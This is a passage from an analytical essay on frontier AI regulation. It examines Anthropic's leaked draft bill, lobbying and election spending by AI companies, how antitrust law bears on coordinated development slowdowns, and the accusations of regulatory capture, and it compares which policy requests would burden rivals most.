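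Anthropic confirmed the draft and at first defended it as a set of sensible policies it had promoted since June, when Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would rewrite part of the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted and that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains.

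Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing. A lobbyist's first offer tends to anchor the negotiation, and Anthropic's would have overridden state laws when Amodei had been publicly opposing federal attempts to override them without a national standard. Six weeks later he wanted states to be free to go further "in most areas". Either the company changed its mind or its public position was stronger than its private one. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the change followed a leak.

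### Lobbying and election money

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The disclosure forms list the bills a company discussed and the total it spent, but companies don't have to state which side they took, so readers can't tell from the forms whether anyone lobbied for or against a limit on superintelligence.

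Election spending is a better guide to what donors want, though not always to what their companies want. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gives as an individual. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

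This makes it unlikely that the leading firms are working together to buy regulation, as a simple account of regulatory capture would have it. They were on opposite sides, and considerably more money went to opposing strict rules than to supporting them. Brockman has helped pay for a campaign against a state law that mainly requires disclosure, but he has also signed an essay asking for limits on superintelligence. These positions are compatible if he wants companies to set the limits.

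### What antitrust law allows

American law treats asking for a rule very differently from agreeing to behave as though it existed.

Companies can legally lobby together for a law even if their aim is to ruin a competitor. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking business. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, didn't forbid this, whatever the railways' motive. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly ask Congress to pass the Sanders and Casar bill, or a speed limit that would cripple every startup, without violating the Sherman Act. This protection doesn't cover shams, where a company uses the process itself to hurt a rival, for example by filing baseless objections just to delay it.

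The protection for lobbying is weaker when the rule-maker is private. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a private association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. States routinely turned that code into law, but the court still refused to treat the scheme as lobbying. Companies could likewise be liable if they rigged safety standards against a rival through the self-regulatory body that the White House task force may let industry leaders create.

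Agreements to slow down are riskier still. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including competition to build better products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled by promising not to conspire in this way. A good motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low-priced work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition was dangerous, and AI developers say something similar about racing. Developers could reply that the engineers restricted prices while a pause restricts a hazardous activity, and a court might give that more weight.

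Within days of the September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the business that now includes xAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint as built from the companies' public statements. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the agreement could harm paying subscribers, presumably because they would wait longer for better models.

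The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. A company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't break antitrust law, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that rivals doing the same thing at the same time isn't enough for a case to proceed. The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain proposed restrictions to eight film distributors in a letter that named all of them. All eight complied, and the court inferred an agreement. Amodei's essay was a public proposal to competitors, and several said yes within hours.

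But the distributors then did what the letter asked. The AI companies have no common schedule and have acted at different times for different reasons, and it isn't clear that Google DeepMind has slowed at all. The case looks weak on those facts, but it would get stronger if the companies began to delay training together, as they say they want to. Altman's refusal to wait for a waiver is lawful as long as OpenAI decides alone.

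### What a waiver would change

With an antitrust waiver, companies could agree on a date to stop training, inspect one another's computers and punish any company that cheated, without risking lawsuits for three times the damage they caused. The waiver wouldn't oblige any company to join the agreement.

The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to prosecute, but consumers and state governments could still sue, so full protection would need a statute. The Defense Production Act may already provide it. The act lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims, provided that the attorney general finds no less anticompetitive way to achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 for pandemic supplies. It is doubtful that an act about national defence covers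 slowing AI, though a government that called uncontrolled AI a security threat might try to use it. American permission also wouldn't protect the companies in the EU, where, as Constantin observed, they have nobody to ask for a waiver.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Amodei's September essay gives this suspicion some support, because it said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An antitrust lawyer would regard an agreement that spares every participant from having to compete as a cartel.

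A pact among the leading companies would be an unusual cartel, because outsiders could catch up while the members waited. It would endanger challengers if it covered resources they need. For example, Google and Microsoft own much of the computing capacity that smaller developers rent, and a pact that set "safety" conditions for renting it could shut those developers out. A sensible antitrust waiver would cover only the timing of training and release, expire after a year or two, and require a government official at every meeting. A legal limit on the pace of development would make most of this unnecessary, because each company would be obeying the law.

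### The accusation of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an advocate of open-weight models, made a similar accusation a month later. After Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model, LeCun told a senator alarmed by the news that the senator was being played by people who wanted regulation to eliminate open-source models.

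Both men had interests of their own. Sacks is a technology investor, and LeCun's employer had built its AI strategy on giving models away. Their argument doesn't depend on those interests, and the events of 2026 have made it stronger. The firms asking for limits are ahead of their competitors. Anthropic's legislative principles closely match what it already does, so a law based on them would require other developers to adopt its practices. One of its drafts would have let developers pay their own evaluators. It also wants permission to coordinate with rivals that could otherwise overtake it.

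David Karpf makes a related criticism in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), without alleging bad faith. He thinks Amodei is right about the danger but fails to see that his moral concerns and his self-interest will never line up. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slower industry but not to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He adds that the bank supervisors Amodei uses as a model are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties, which a voluntary arrangement with METR lacks. The November essay partly answers that criticism by asking for a law.

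The companies mainly reply that they want small firms left alone. Lawfare found that Amodei repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for young companies that aren't at the frontier. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which mostly exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei has pointed out that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. In its November essay, OpenAI praises competition for giving people choice and preventing concentration of power.

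The reply is right about companies that make legal software or small chatbots, since a rule that applies only at the frontier would have little effect on them. But those companies are unlikely to displace Anthropic. Companies about to reach the frontier might, and they would lose the exemption just as they became serious competitors.

OpenAI's history is the best evidence against a long-standing plan to use regulation to shut out rivals. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which capture theory predicts an established firm will want. Two years later, when OpenAI had more rivals to exclude and more to gain from a licence, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A firm pursuing capture would more likely have kept asking for licensing.

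### Which requests would burden rivals more

The motive matters less than the effect, and the requests differ a good deal in that respect.

| Request | Cost to the company asking | Cost to its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Low, because Anthropic does this already | Higher for a firm just reaching the frontier, none for firms below it |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | High for whoever leads | Lower for followers, if the rule compares models with the best one available |
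| Safeguards that match each capability threshold | Moderate | Very high for open-weight developers |
| Tighter chip controls on China | Close to none | High for Chinese developers and for Nvidia |
| Antitrust waiver | None, since it removes a legal risk | Depends on who may join and what the pact covers |
| High bar for blocking a release (October draft) | None, since it limits regulators | None, because it protects every frontier developer |
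| OpenAI's limit relative to people | Unknown without a number | Unknown without a number |

The waiting period is the part of Amodei's proposal that is hardest to explain as self-interest. It applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, which are the ones the leading company trains. If the wait delayed the leader by two months, in line with Lifland's estimate, and a follower four months behind didn't have to wait, the leader would lose half its lead. But if the rule compares each model with the developer's own previous one, it would favour the leader, because a follower would have to wait just to catch up. The proposal doesn't specify which comparison applies, though Amodei could settle this with one sentence. The British bill's phrase "material improvement" has the same ambiguity.

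Chip controls are the clearest example of a policy that Anthropic can support at almost no cost to itself. It sells models, not chips, and the controls would hold back Chinese developers and might even make chips cheaper for it. There is also a respectable security argument for the controls, and a national limit on the speed of AI development would be much riskier without them.

The threshold rule would do most to confirm LeCun's fears. A closed developer can show that it filters requests, watches for abuse and can withdraw a model. An open-weight developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the parameters. An honest regulator might therefore refuse open models at a level where it approved closed ones. This refusal would be correct if the models are as dangerous as Anthropic thinks, and it would also remove the free competitors that most limit what Anthropic can charge. Legislators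 could reduce this commercial advantage by setting each threshold at a measured level of danger, such as the hacking ability of a model that is already public, so that open developers could publish anything that added no new risk.

OpenAI's proposal can't be judged in this way until someone specifies the numerical limit. A fixed limit slightly above today's best models would let rivals catch up with OpenAI within months. A limit that rose whenever a developer proved that its safeguards worked would favour the companies with the largest safety teams, including OpenAI.
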